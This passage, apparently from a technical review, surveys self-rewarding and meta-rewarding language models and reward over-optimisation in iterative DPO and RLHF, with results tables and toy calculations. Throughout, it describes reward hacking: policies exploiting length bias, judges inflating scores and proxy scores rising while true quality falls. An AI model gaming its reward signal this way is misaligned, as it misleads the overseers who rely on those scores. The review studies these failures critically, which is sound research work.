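The AlpacaEval win rate doubled. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, the second model beat the first on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%, and the third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers also judged answers to 50 prompts blind, and later models again did better against the baseline.

The most impressive comparison is with Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta built from the same pretrained model using over a million human annotations. The third self-rewarding model had an AlpacaEval win rate of 20.44%, compared with 13.87% for Llama 2-Chat. The self-rewarding model relied on Llama 2-Chat for its training prompts, but a prompt carries little information about which answers are good.

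It is hard to know how much of the gain came from length. The third model's answers were more than twice as long as the first model's, and this version of the AlpacaEval score did not correct for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may have affected the results.

The model improved little on the mathematics and logical reasoning questions in AlpacaEval, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell. Its scores also fell by about four points on a set of difficult science questions and on a test of factual recall, but its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed level. The researchers conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has. They add that their prompts, which resembled those in Open Assistant, had little to do with many of these tests.

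### Did the judge get better?

The judge's agreement with human rankings rose from 65.1% before training on any judgments to 81.7% in the third model. Most of this rise came from training on the seed judgments, which raised agreement to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding training added three points. The test set had 541 answers to roughly 190 prompts, which makes about 500 pairs. With that many pairs, an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of nearly two points, so the three-point gain suggests an improvement but doesn't establish one.

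That test also used human-written answers. In training, the judge graded the policy's own answers, which changed considerably from one model to the next. A judge could become slightly better at ranking human answers and still misjudge answers in a style the policy had recently developed.

In a small experiment from *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), GPT-3.5 repeatedly revised essays using scores and feedback from the same model. The judge's scores drifted away from those of human readers, while the scores of a language-model judge outside the loop stayed close to the human scores. No training took place, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when author and judge were given different numbers of earlier drafts. But the experiment shows that a judge can be reasonably accurate in general and still misjudge the answers it helped to produce.

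Agreement with people also cannot show that self-judging overcomes the limits of human raters. A judge better than people would sometimes be right when it disagreed with them, and this test would count each such case as a mistake. A fairer test would use questions whose answers are hard for people to assess but which experts or a computer can check later. Yuan and colleagues did not run such a test. They also did not train an ordinary reward model on the same human rankings for comparison, which would have shown whether the self-judge had become better than what those labels could produce.

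The loop was also less self-contained than its name suggests. A separate, fixed model wrote the prompts, and Claude 2's evaluations determined when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Claude 2 compared the policy's answers to 253 validation prompts with those from the previous checkpoint. If the policy had begun to exploit its own judge in ways that Claude 2 rated poorly, these comparisons would have tended to screen out the worst checkpoints.

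Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary. They tested a single setting, did no safety evaluation, and left open whether reward hacking can occur in their framework.

### Training the judge as well

After the seed stage, the training data in this method contains answers but no new examples of grading, so any improvement in judging has to carry over from learning to answer. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, saw this as a major limitation, because a policy that improves faster than its judge may plateau or start to exploit the judge. To address this, they had the model also grade its own gradings.

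"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first trained it on the same kind of seed judgments. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer eleven times. For each prompt, the researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most, showed the model two of its judgments of that answer, and asked which followed the scoring rules better. The paper calls the model a meta-judge in this role.

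The researchers gave the meta-judge each pair of judgments in both orders, to reduce the effect of any preference for the first one. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and paired the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated. They then used DPO to train the model on pairs of judgments and pairs of answers, except in the last two rounds, which used only pairs of answers.

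Wu and colleagues also changed how they chose pairs of answers, because their judge favoured long ones. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has an average score of 4.8, the worst has 3.8, and the length-control parameter is 0.4. They then pick the shortest answer scoring at least 4.4 as the winner and the longest answer scoring 4.2 or less as the loser. Setting the parameter to zero restores the usual choice of best and worst.

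As a baseline, they ran ordinary self-rewarding training on the same model, also with measures to limit response length. This baseline is in effect a second test of Yuan and colleagues' claim, on a model about one-ninth the size.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Self-rewarding: agreement with people | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 61.5 |
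| Meta-rewarding: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Meta-rewarding: agreement with people | 63.2 | 57.7 | 66.6 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Self-rewarding training raised the win rate by ten points, and this time answer length hardly changed. So the gain in Yuan and colleagues' experiment was probably not all due to length. But the judge's agreement with people did not rise steadily and ended slightly below where it started. The decline is too small to mean much with only 190 test prompts, but there is no sign that the judge improved along with the policy.

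A judge this weak can still train a better policy if its errors mostly average out. Choosing the best and worst of seven answers also gives it easier comparisons. When the final self-rewarding model chose pairs this way from the starting model's answers, GPT-4 agreed with 64% of its choices. On pairs sampled without this selection, GPT-4 agreed with it only 53% of the time.

Another method keeps the judge entirely fixed. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on its own fresh answers, using a frozen copy of the starting model to compare them. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 2.97 on a summarisation task, compared with 2.78 for conventional RLHF, according to a separate scoring model. The judge had first learned from human preferences, and it supplied probabilities instead of wins and losses, which may explain part of the advantage.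 Still, a model can evidently improve by training on its own judgments even if its judgment doesn't improve.

Training on judgments helped for a while. The meta-rewarding model's agreement with people reached 66.6% in the second round, then fell back to its starting level. In that second round, GPT-4 agreed with 62% of the answer pairs the meta-rewarding model chose and 55% of those the self-rewarding model chose. By the fourth round, both figures were 64%. The meta-rewarding policy still led by four points on AlpacaEval, but its lead on Arena-Hard, 29.1 to 27.3, was within the margin of error.

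The meta-judge had also developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it initially chose the higher one 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. DPO therefore nearly always rewarded the more generous judgment, and the judge learned to score generously. Its average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 in two rounds.

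DPO uses only the order of the scores, so generous scoring becomes a problem when so many answers score close to 5 that the judge can no longer separate them. For a time, the judge still separated them with scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the instructions asked for whole numbers. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured the judgment it read first, which Wu and colleagues say hindered further improvement in the third round. The meta-judge thus added another possible source of error to the loop, with nothing outside the model to correct it.

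The more recent *J-Zero* (2026) reports a somewhat more encouraging result from a system that writes its own tasks and updates its judge along with the policy. On RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models, the judge's accuracy rose steadily from 92.6% to 94.0%, with the largest gain, 3.7 points, in chat. This is evidence that a judge can improve inside such a loop, or at least that it doesn't have to get worse. But the judge was already very accurate, the average gain was small, and the test again used a fixed set of answers.

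### Using DPO's own reward as the label

A model trained with DPO can also score answers without a grading prompt, because it has an implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used this reward to label new answers. They call the method DICE, and its score for an answer y is:

score(y) = β log( π_now(y|x) / π_before(y|x) ) − α · length(y)

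Here π_now is the current policy and π_before is the model before the latest round of DPO. Apart from the length penalty, the score measures how much that round raised an answer's probability. If DPO made one answer seven times as likely and another half as likely, the first is preferred, and the next round raises its probability further.

At the start, π_now has already been trained on an ordinary preference dataset, so the score applies that dataset's preferences to new answers, much as a reward model would. From the second round on, the score also reflects training on labels that came partly from the model itself. To keep training on the original labels too, Chen and colleagues mixed some of the old preference pairs into every round. The best share of old pairs was half for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and a tenth for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

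In each round, the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, and DPO trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The researchers compared this with a version in which the policy graded its own answers using Yuan and colleagues' prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, grading prompt | 12.7 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 14.0 |
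| Zephyr, implicit reward | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3, grading prompt | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3, implicit reward | 18.2 | 25.1 | 27.6 | 20.6 |

The implicit reward did better than prompted grading in the first two rounds, partly because its scores are more precise than the whole numbers that prompting produces. The comparison is a little unfair to prompted grading, since these models had no seed judgments to learn from. In the third round, the implicit reward lost most of its earlier gains. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round contributed to this, but they did not test it. They describe the lack of continued improvement as an open problem.

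Much of the gain also depended on the length penalty. Without it, the winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. The researchers chose the penalty's weight, α, to bring this difference close to zero. When Zephyr was trained only on its own labels, the first round raised its length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 18.9% with the penalty, but only to 13.3% without it. Doubling the penalty shortened the average answer to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%. The self-generated labels were therefore useful only after the researchers corrected for a length bias they already knew about.

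Chen and colleagues compared a model's own implicit reward with a separate reward model trained on the same preference data, a comparison missing from Yuan and colleagues' work. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, and the separate reward model on 62.4%. Another reward model, trained on 555,000 preference pairs, agreed on 65.6%.

The choice of test pairs probably exaggerates the model's apparent advantage over outside scorers in judging its own answers. The pairs came from DICE's first-round dataset, which pairs the answers that DICE scored highest and lowest. The implicit reward was therefore tested mostly on answers it scored very differently, an advantage the other models didn't have. Tang and colleagues' earlier experiments also count against the model's advantage, since separate preference models classified their training pairs more accurately than offline policies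 did.

The researchers tuned the method's settings on AlpacaEval, which could have inflated its scores there. To check, they chose the share of old pairs using AlpacaEval and tested it on Arena-Hard, then swapped the two benchmarks. The same values came out best each time. Two rounds raised the Llama 3 model's Arena-Hard score from 22.3 to 39.1.

An even simpler self-reward is the probability the policy already assigns to an answer. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a loop using this reward can recover from a poor starting model, but the proof concerns the policy's confidence in its own preferred answers and does not directly cover written judgments.

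### Judging mathematics one step at a time

Mathematics was the clearest weakness of the original method. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to scoring whole solutions. A long solution can contain one wrong step among many good ones, which makes it hard to choose between a 2 and a 4. When GPT-4o scored whole solutions, it agreed with people only 32% of the time. When it compared two possible next steps, agreement rose to 88%. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, but the gap is large enough to make comparing steps the more promising basis for training.

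Their policy therefore judges a solution while writing it. At each point it proposes six next steps, compares each with the other five, and adds the one with the most wins to the solution. The best and worst steps also form a preference pair. The DPO loss is the usual one, except that it compares two steps following the same partial solution instead of two complete answers.

Suppose the problem is to solve 2x + 6 = 14. One candidate step subtracts 6 from both sides to get 2x = 8, and another divides only the left side by 2 to get x + 3 = 14. The judge can reject the second candidate as wrong without reading the rest of the solution. A judge that saw only the finished solution would have to find the mistake among all the later steps.

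The researchers tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models. They first gave each model seed training on about 29,000 worked solutions and 4,200 step judgments, then ran three rounds of self-rewarding. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% after seed training to 55.7% after the third round. With ordinary self-rewarding, it rose from 51.9% to 53.1%. The 72-billion-parameter model's average rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, but with ordinary self-rewarding it fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

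About four-fifths of the larger model's average gain comes from just eight problems. The average weights six tests equally, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 has only 40. The model solved three more problems on AIME and five more on AMC. It gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points on each of the other four tests. The smaller model's improvement is more convincing because it includes 3.8 points on MATH, a much larger test.

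Judging, by contrast, showed no clear improvement after the seed stage. On 500 held-out step comparisons, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 57.2% before training to 92.8% after the seed stage, then stayed between 91.6% and 92.2% through the three self-rewarding rounds. The larger model rose from 73.4% to 95.6% in the seed stage and finished at 95.6%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the judging ability as increasing over training.

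That seed stage relied on stronger outside judges. The researchers trained a separate reward model on PRM800K, a large collection of labelled reasoning steps, and used it to pair good steps with bad ones. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote judgments of these pairs, and the researchers kept only the judgments that agreed with the reward model and stayed the same when they swapped the order of the steps. The test comparisons came from the same procedure. A score of 95% therefore means that the policy had learned to reproduce those judges' verdicts closely, and it is no evidence that the policy had surpassed them.

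As training went on, the policy wrote solutions with fewer, longer steps. On MATH, the larger model went from 8.4 steps per solution to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length, so the total length stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues think this reflects the judge's preferences as well as better reasoning. When a judge compares single steps, it may rate one that gets further towards the answer more highly, so the policy can win more often by doing more in each step.

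## Over-optimising a scorer that stays fixed

In ordinary iterative DPO, the scorer is usually a separate reward model that stays the same in every round, unlike a self-judge, which changes along with the policy it grades. Keeping the scorer fixed makes the effects of its errors easier to measure. The main danger is reward over-optimisation, in which the scorer's ratings keep rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls.

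### Measuring over-optimisation

Detecting over-optimisation requires both a proxy score, which comes from the reward model used in training, and a gold score, which represents true quality. People would be the natural source of gold scores, but following a policy throughout training would take far too many ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a second reward model in place of people.

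Their 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the winner. The team trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track both the gold and proxy scores for as long as the optimisation ran.

They plotted the scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed a simple formula:

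gold score = d · ( a − b · log d )

The constant a describes how much optimisation helps at first, and b how quickly the benefit wears off. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a slightly smaller b can delay it considerably. With a = 1, for example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for every proxy, and larger proxies did better because their b was smaller.

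More labels also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, but did not raise the score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

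True quality will rise less than the proxy score even when the proxy's errors are only random noise. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus noise, and quality and noise vary by the same amount. An answer that scores two points above average will then, on average, be only one point better in true quality, because the other point comes from noise. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, so this kind of noise can explain a growing gap between the proxy and gold scores but not a fall in the gold score. A fall requires errors that behave differently, such as errors that grow larger on the unusual answers the policy learns to write.

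### Offline DPO over-optimises too

A natural explanation is that the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. If so, offline DPO should be safe, because it never does this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), including two of DPO's inventors, tested whether it is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. It used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, the constant that sets the strength of the KL penalty. There was no separate reward model, so there was no proxy score to plot. The gold score was the share of 256 test posts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

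With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from the reference model. The formula from the reinforcement learning experiments fitted these results well, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. Runs with weak penalties did best after a quarter of the data and then deteriorated. Repeated training on the same examples can't have caused this, because no pair had yet been used twice.

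The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest one showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so these usual training statistics did not reveal over-optimisation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives them equal probabilities. The dataset contains two comparisons of the first two answers, one won by each, and the third answer never appears. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever the policy gives the first two answers equal probabilities, whether that is 49% each or 1% each with 98% on the third. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so they leave much of the policy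 undetermined in the same way. In a toy model with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, though the amount varied considerably between DPO runs.

DPO therefore over-optimises both offline and online, but for different reasons. Offline data leaves some answers unlabelled, while an online scorer grades those answers but may grade them wrongly. With a reasonable scorer, online training still seems better, since Tang and colleagues' online policies reached a higher peak performance than their offline ones before declining.

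### What a moving reference model does

Developers who run iterative DPO can replace the reference model with the latest policy after each round. The KL penalty then applies only to how far the policy moves in that round, not to how far it has moved since the start.

Suppose that the reference moves and that each round reaches the exact optimum given by the formula behind DPO. Leaving out the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one:

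π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp( r/β )

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp( r/β ) ∝ π₀ · exp( 2r/β )

π_T ∝ π₀ · exp( T·r/β )

T rounds with a penalty of β produce the same policy as one round with a penalty of β/T. For example, five rounds at β = 0.5 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1.

Suppose that β = 1 and the reward model gives long answers an undeserved bonus of 0.2. One round multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally good short one by e^0.2, or 1.22, and five rounds multiply them by e^1, or 2.72. If half the answers are long at the start, 55% are long after one round and 73% after five.

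Real differences in quality grow in the same way, so the first rounds usually help. Problems come from rare answers that the scorer greatly overrates. In the invented example below, ordinary and flawed answers are worth 0, and good ones are worth 2. The scorer rates ordinary and good answers correctly but gives flawed ones 3. Again, β = 1 and the reference moves.

| Rounds | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Scorer's average | True average |
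|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 22% | 71% | 6% | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3% | 78% | 19% | 2.13 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.39 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 2.83 | 0.34 |

The result follows the familiar pattern, rising to a peak in the second round and then falling. If the reference were fixed, every round would have the same optimum, and the policy's values would stay at those in the row for round 1 however long training continued.

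Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a version of this for a simple policy that predicts a number and earns more reward the closer it comes to the right one. If the penalty β and the starting variance are both 1, the share of the initial error left after t rounds is 1/(1 + 2t), which is a third after one round and an eleventh after five. One round with a penalty of β/t gives the same result. Their scorer is perfect, so the policy approaches the right number, but it would approach a wrong number just as quickly if the scorer gave that number the highest reward. The variance of the policy's answers shrinks at the same rate as the error.

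In practice, a DPO round normally ends after one or a few passes through the data, well before the policy reaches the optimum, so the policy may drift much less per round than the formula implies.

Preference labels can amplify a small bias in the reward model. The higher-scoring answer gets the same label whether it leads by 0.2 points or by 2, and fitting such labels perfectly would mean widening DPO's margin between winner and loser without limit. A small bonus for length can therefore have a large effect if it often decides which answer wins. The size of that effect depends on the learning rate and when training stops.

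The formula also treats every answer separately, but a neural network changes similar answers together. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the winner became more likely, and so did a paraphrase of it that was not in the data. After a step on a whole batch, many of the winners became less likely. The researchers attribute this drop to interference between related answers.

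A moving reference is not always worse than a fixed one. Dong and colleagues kept theirs fixed, but in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs it was the fixed reference that led to collapse. PPO implicitly penalises moving away from a recent policy, and Gao and colleagues found that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty for moving away from the original policy, though they could not explain why.

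### Longer answers

Length bias is the best-documented flaw that policies exploit, partly because length is easy to measure. People often prefer a fuller answer, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, answers more than doubled in length. Offline DPO also tends to lengthen answers. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers kept getting longer during DPO training after the true win rate had stopped improving.

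They also measured how much of DPO's implicit reward could be predicted from length alone. Length predicted much more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more at every model size when the policy had less room to move away from the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or a tight KL budget, relies on the simplest feature that separates winners from losers. If so, a stronger KL penalty reduces the total drift, but length accounts for a larger share of it.

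Developers can correct for length when they label answers, train on the labels, or evaluate the resulting model. Dong et al. and Chen et al. both applied a length penalty when labelling, but the win rate of Chen et al.'s model fell when the penalty was too large.

Another option is to add a length term to the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues tried on their 2.8-billion-parameter model. The resulting policy had higher length-corrected win rates, but it still over-optimised, possibly more than before. When it stayed close to the reference, it did worse than ordinary DPO. The policy must therefore have been exploiting something besides length, though the experiment does not show what.

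Length-controlled evaluation keeps developers from mistaking longer answers for better ones, but it doesn't affect training unless they use it to choose settings or checkpoints. It works only because people already know about the bias and can count characters, whereas flattery and false confidence are much harder to measure. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the length bias looks tractable, but correcting it doesn't solve the more general problem.

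### Does a third round do harm?

The results of two recent experiments seem to conflict on whether a few rounds of iterative DPO are enough to cause over-optimisation. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, report that performance declined in the third round, and attribute this to errors that the moving reference carried from one round to the next. Kim and colleagues ran two rounds and found "no consistent evidence of reward hacking".

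| | Fu and Xue | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 (Tülu 3), 8 billion parameters |
| Rounds with new answers | 3, counting the initial human pairs as the first | 2 |
| Reference model | Previous policy | Previous policy |
| Scorer | UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Reward-8B |
| Labels flipped at random | 10% in the main test | None |
| Outside check | GPT-4.1-nano as judge | Four standard benchmarks |

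Fu and Xue measured how often GPT-4.1-nano rated the policy's answers above the starting model's. This win rate was 56.8% after the first round, 61.5% after the second and 59.7% after the third. The drop is small for a test with 1,000 prompts. On prompts from a different dataset, the drop was clearer, from 57.4% to 51.1%.

The amount of noise in the labels made a large difference:

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
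|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Without flipped labels, the policy was still improving in the third round, although its reference moved in the same way. So the moving reference alone did not cause the decline, at least within three rounds.

The decline also differs from over-optimisation as Gao and colleagues measured it. UltraRM, which Fu and Xue call their gold model, scored the finished policies, but it had also labelled the answers used for training, and some of those labels were then flipped. If the policy had been exploiting UltraRM, the policy's score should have kept rising, but it fell from 0.621 to 0.589 in the third round. This suggests that the wrong labels damaged the policy. A separate length problem may have contributed, since the length-controlled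 win rate fell from 28.7% to 23.4%, and Dong and colleagues had found that UltraRM favours long answers.

As a remedy, Fu and Xue replace the reference with a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far, learning the weights from preference pairs. With 10% of labels flipped, this raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4%. With no labels flipped, it still raised the win rate from 63.9% to 70.8%, so most of the benefit seems to come from something other than repairing noisy labels. One possible explanation is that the average changes more slowly than the latest policy, which makes it a steadier reference.

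Kim and colleagues started from an existing preference dataset. In each round, the policy generated 16 answers per prompt, and the highest-scoring one replaced the current preferred answer if it scored higher. The second-round policy beat a policy trained with ordinary DPO on the original dataset in 58.6% of comparisons, but the judge was the reward model used in training. This comparison cannot detect reward hacking, because a policy that exploits the reward model would also win.

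The benchmarks are a better check for over-optimisation. The researchers used them this way, reasoning that a decline in general abilities would be a sign of it.

| | Ordinary DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.0 | 62.9 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.9 | 55.2 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 80.5 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 76.2 | 76.2 | 68.6 |

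The researchers describe these scores as largely stable, but after the second round all four are below the baseline, and the instruction-following score has dropped by 7.6 points while the reward continued to rise. By their own standard, this is a warning sign of reward hacking, though not proof, because training on a narrow set of prompts can also make a model worse at other tasks.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Both policies improved through the second round on their main measure, and Kim and colleagues stopped there. They added no noise to their labels, and without noise Fu and Xue's policy did not decline either. Neither group reports the KL divergence from the starting model, so we cannot tell how far along the curve either policy was. A better test would run more rounds, keep the scorer fixed, and plot an independent judge's ratings against KL divergence after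 each round.

### How far a fixed scorer can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a better proxy, but no neat formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the greatest achievable improvement in true quality grows roughly as:

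√( min( log M , K ) )

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in the paper's model they contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best answer they cover. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n answers is on average at most √(2 log n) standard deviations better than a typical one, which is where the log M comes from. The limit is 3.7 standard deviations for a thousand answers and only 5.3 for a million.

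The useful KL budget is therefore about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Moving further from the starting policy brings no more true improvement and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the budget would require squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a much larger gold model with 70 billion parameters. Each proxy then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), even when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

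The researchers did not train any policies, and their theory does not cover preferences collected during training. It also assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of another, whereas real reward models learn from similarities between answers. The formula is therefore a poor guide to the exact KL budget for a DPO run, but it helps explain why extra rounds with the same scorer eventually stop helping. Training on the thousands of pairs that the reward model labels in each round moves the policy further from its starting point without increasing M, because those pairs contain no preferences beyond those the reward model has already learned.

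Developers can get somewhat more out of the same comparisons with an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in details such as their random starting weights. The models' scores tend to be close together for familiar answers and far apart for strange ones, so a wide spread suggests that a score is unreliable. Suppose three models score an ordinary answer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 1.0, 1.2 and 4.5. The strange answer has the higher average, but the ordinary one wins if developers use each answer's lowest score.

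Taking the lowest score from three reward models works only where the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same labels to prefer longer answers, even the lowest score for a padded answer will be high. Aouad and colleagues cite ensembles as one way to reduce over-optimisation. One of the papers they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), concludes in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

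## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy stops writing the kind of answers the reward model learned from. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the field, explains that the starting model's answers mostly earn low rewards. A reward model trained on them has seen few of the better answers that come later, and its high scores can stop matching human preferences. The usual remedy is to sample answers from the new policy, ask people to label them, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The review calls this effective but slow and expensive.

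Retraining on the policy's own outputs also lets the policy determine what its reward model learns from, a problem that Casper and colleagues pointed out. As a result, retraining corrects overrating more readily than underrating. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that open with a compliment and underrates answers that use an analogy. A policy trained with it will produce plenty of compliments and hardly any analogies. Accurate labels on those answers can correct the first error, but the second remains because there are too few analogies to reveal it, and the policy keeps avoiding them.

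### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much retraining helps. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human labellers. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these labels, then trained the policy against it with 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could move far from its starting point. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

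In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell steeply, becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, and the gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every version still over-optimised slightly after four rounds.

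Average scores don't show all of the remaining difference between the two models' scores. In every round, the full distributions drifted apart again once the policy had moved far enough.

They also compared training the reward model on the newest 1,000 pairs, on 1,000 sampled from all rounds, and on every pair collected so far. Using every pair worked best. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the newest pairs alone, so the advantage of pooling probably comes mostly from having more labels. Fresh answers also help. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the newest pairs had no more labels than the first-round one, yet the policy still avoided the steep fall. This comparison is less certain than the others because it had only four seeds.

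Combining old reward models worked less well than pooling their data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging scores or weights did no better than using the newest model alone. With the larger models, averaging scores or taking the lowest score came close to the pooled-data result by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered a great deal. Restarting from the supervised model every round and training against the improved reward model was the most reliable option. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. They attribute this to shrinking variety in the policy's answers, which leaves few different answers for further training to learn from. Starting partway between the previous round's first and last policies gave steady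 improvement on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover. Restarting also discards whatever the policy learned in earlier rounds.

Wolf and colleagues also consider whether such a loop must settle. They borrow the idea of a *performatively stable* model, one that affects its own data but would not change if retrained on the data it produces. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead to a very different policy.

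### How a loop can settle on poor answers

Even if the loop converges, the policy's answers may be poor. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) prove this in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* for a linear reward model trained on error-free labels.

Here is a one-dimensional version that uses the constants from their simplest experiment. Let y be the amount of detail in an explanation, and let readers rate it as follows:

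U(y) = 10 · exp( −0.3 (y − 2)² )

Readers like the output y = 2 best and give it a 10. The reward model can only learn a score of the form w·y, where w is a number it adjusts. The policy maximises w·y − 0.1y², where the second term acts like a KL penalty, so it chooses y = 5w.

Suppose w starts small and each retraining step is small. When w reaches 0.4, the policy writes the ideal explanation. The reward model predicts a rating of 0.8, but readers give 10, so retraining raises w and the policy adds more detail. The process stops near y = 4, where the reward model correctly predicts the readers' rating of 3.1. The reward model is now right about everything the policy writes. It would give the ideal explanation only 1.6, but the policy no longer writes it. Keeping the old ratings would not solve this, since no value of w produces a score that peaks at y = 2.

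### The leader-follower game

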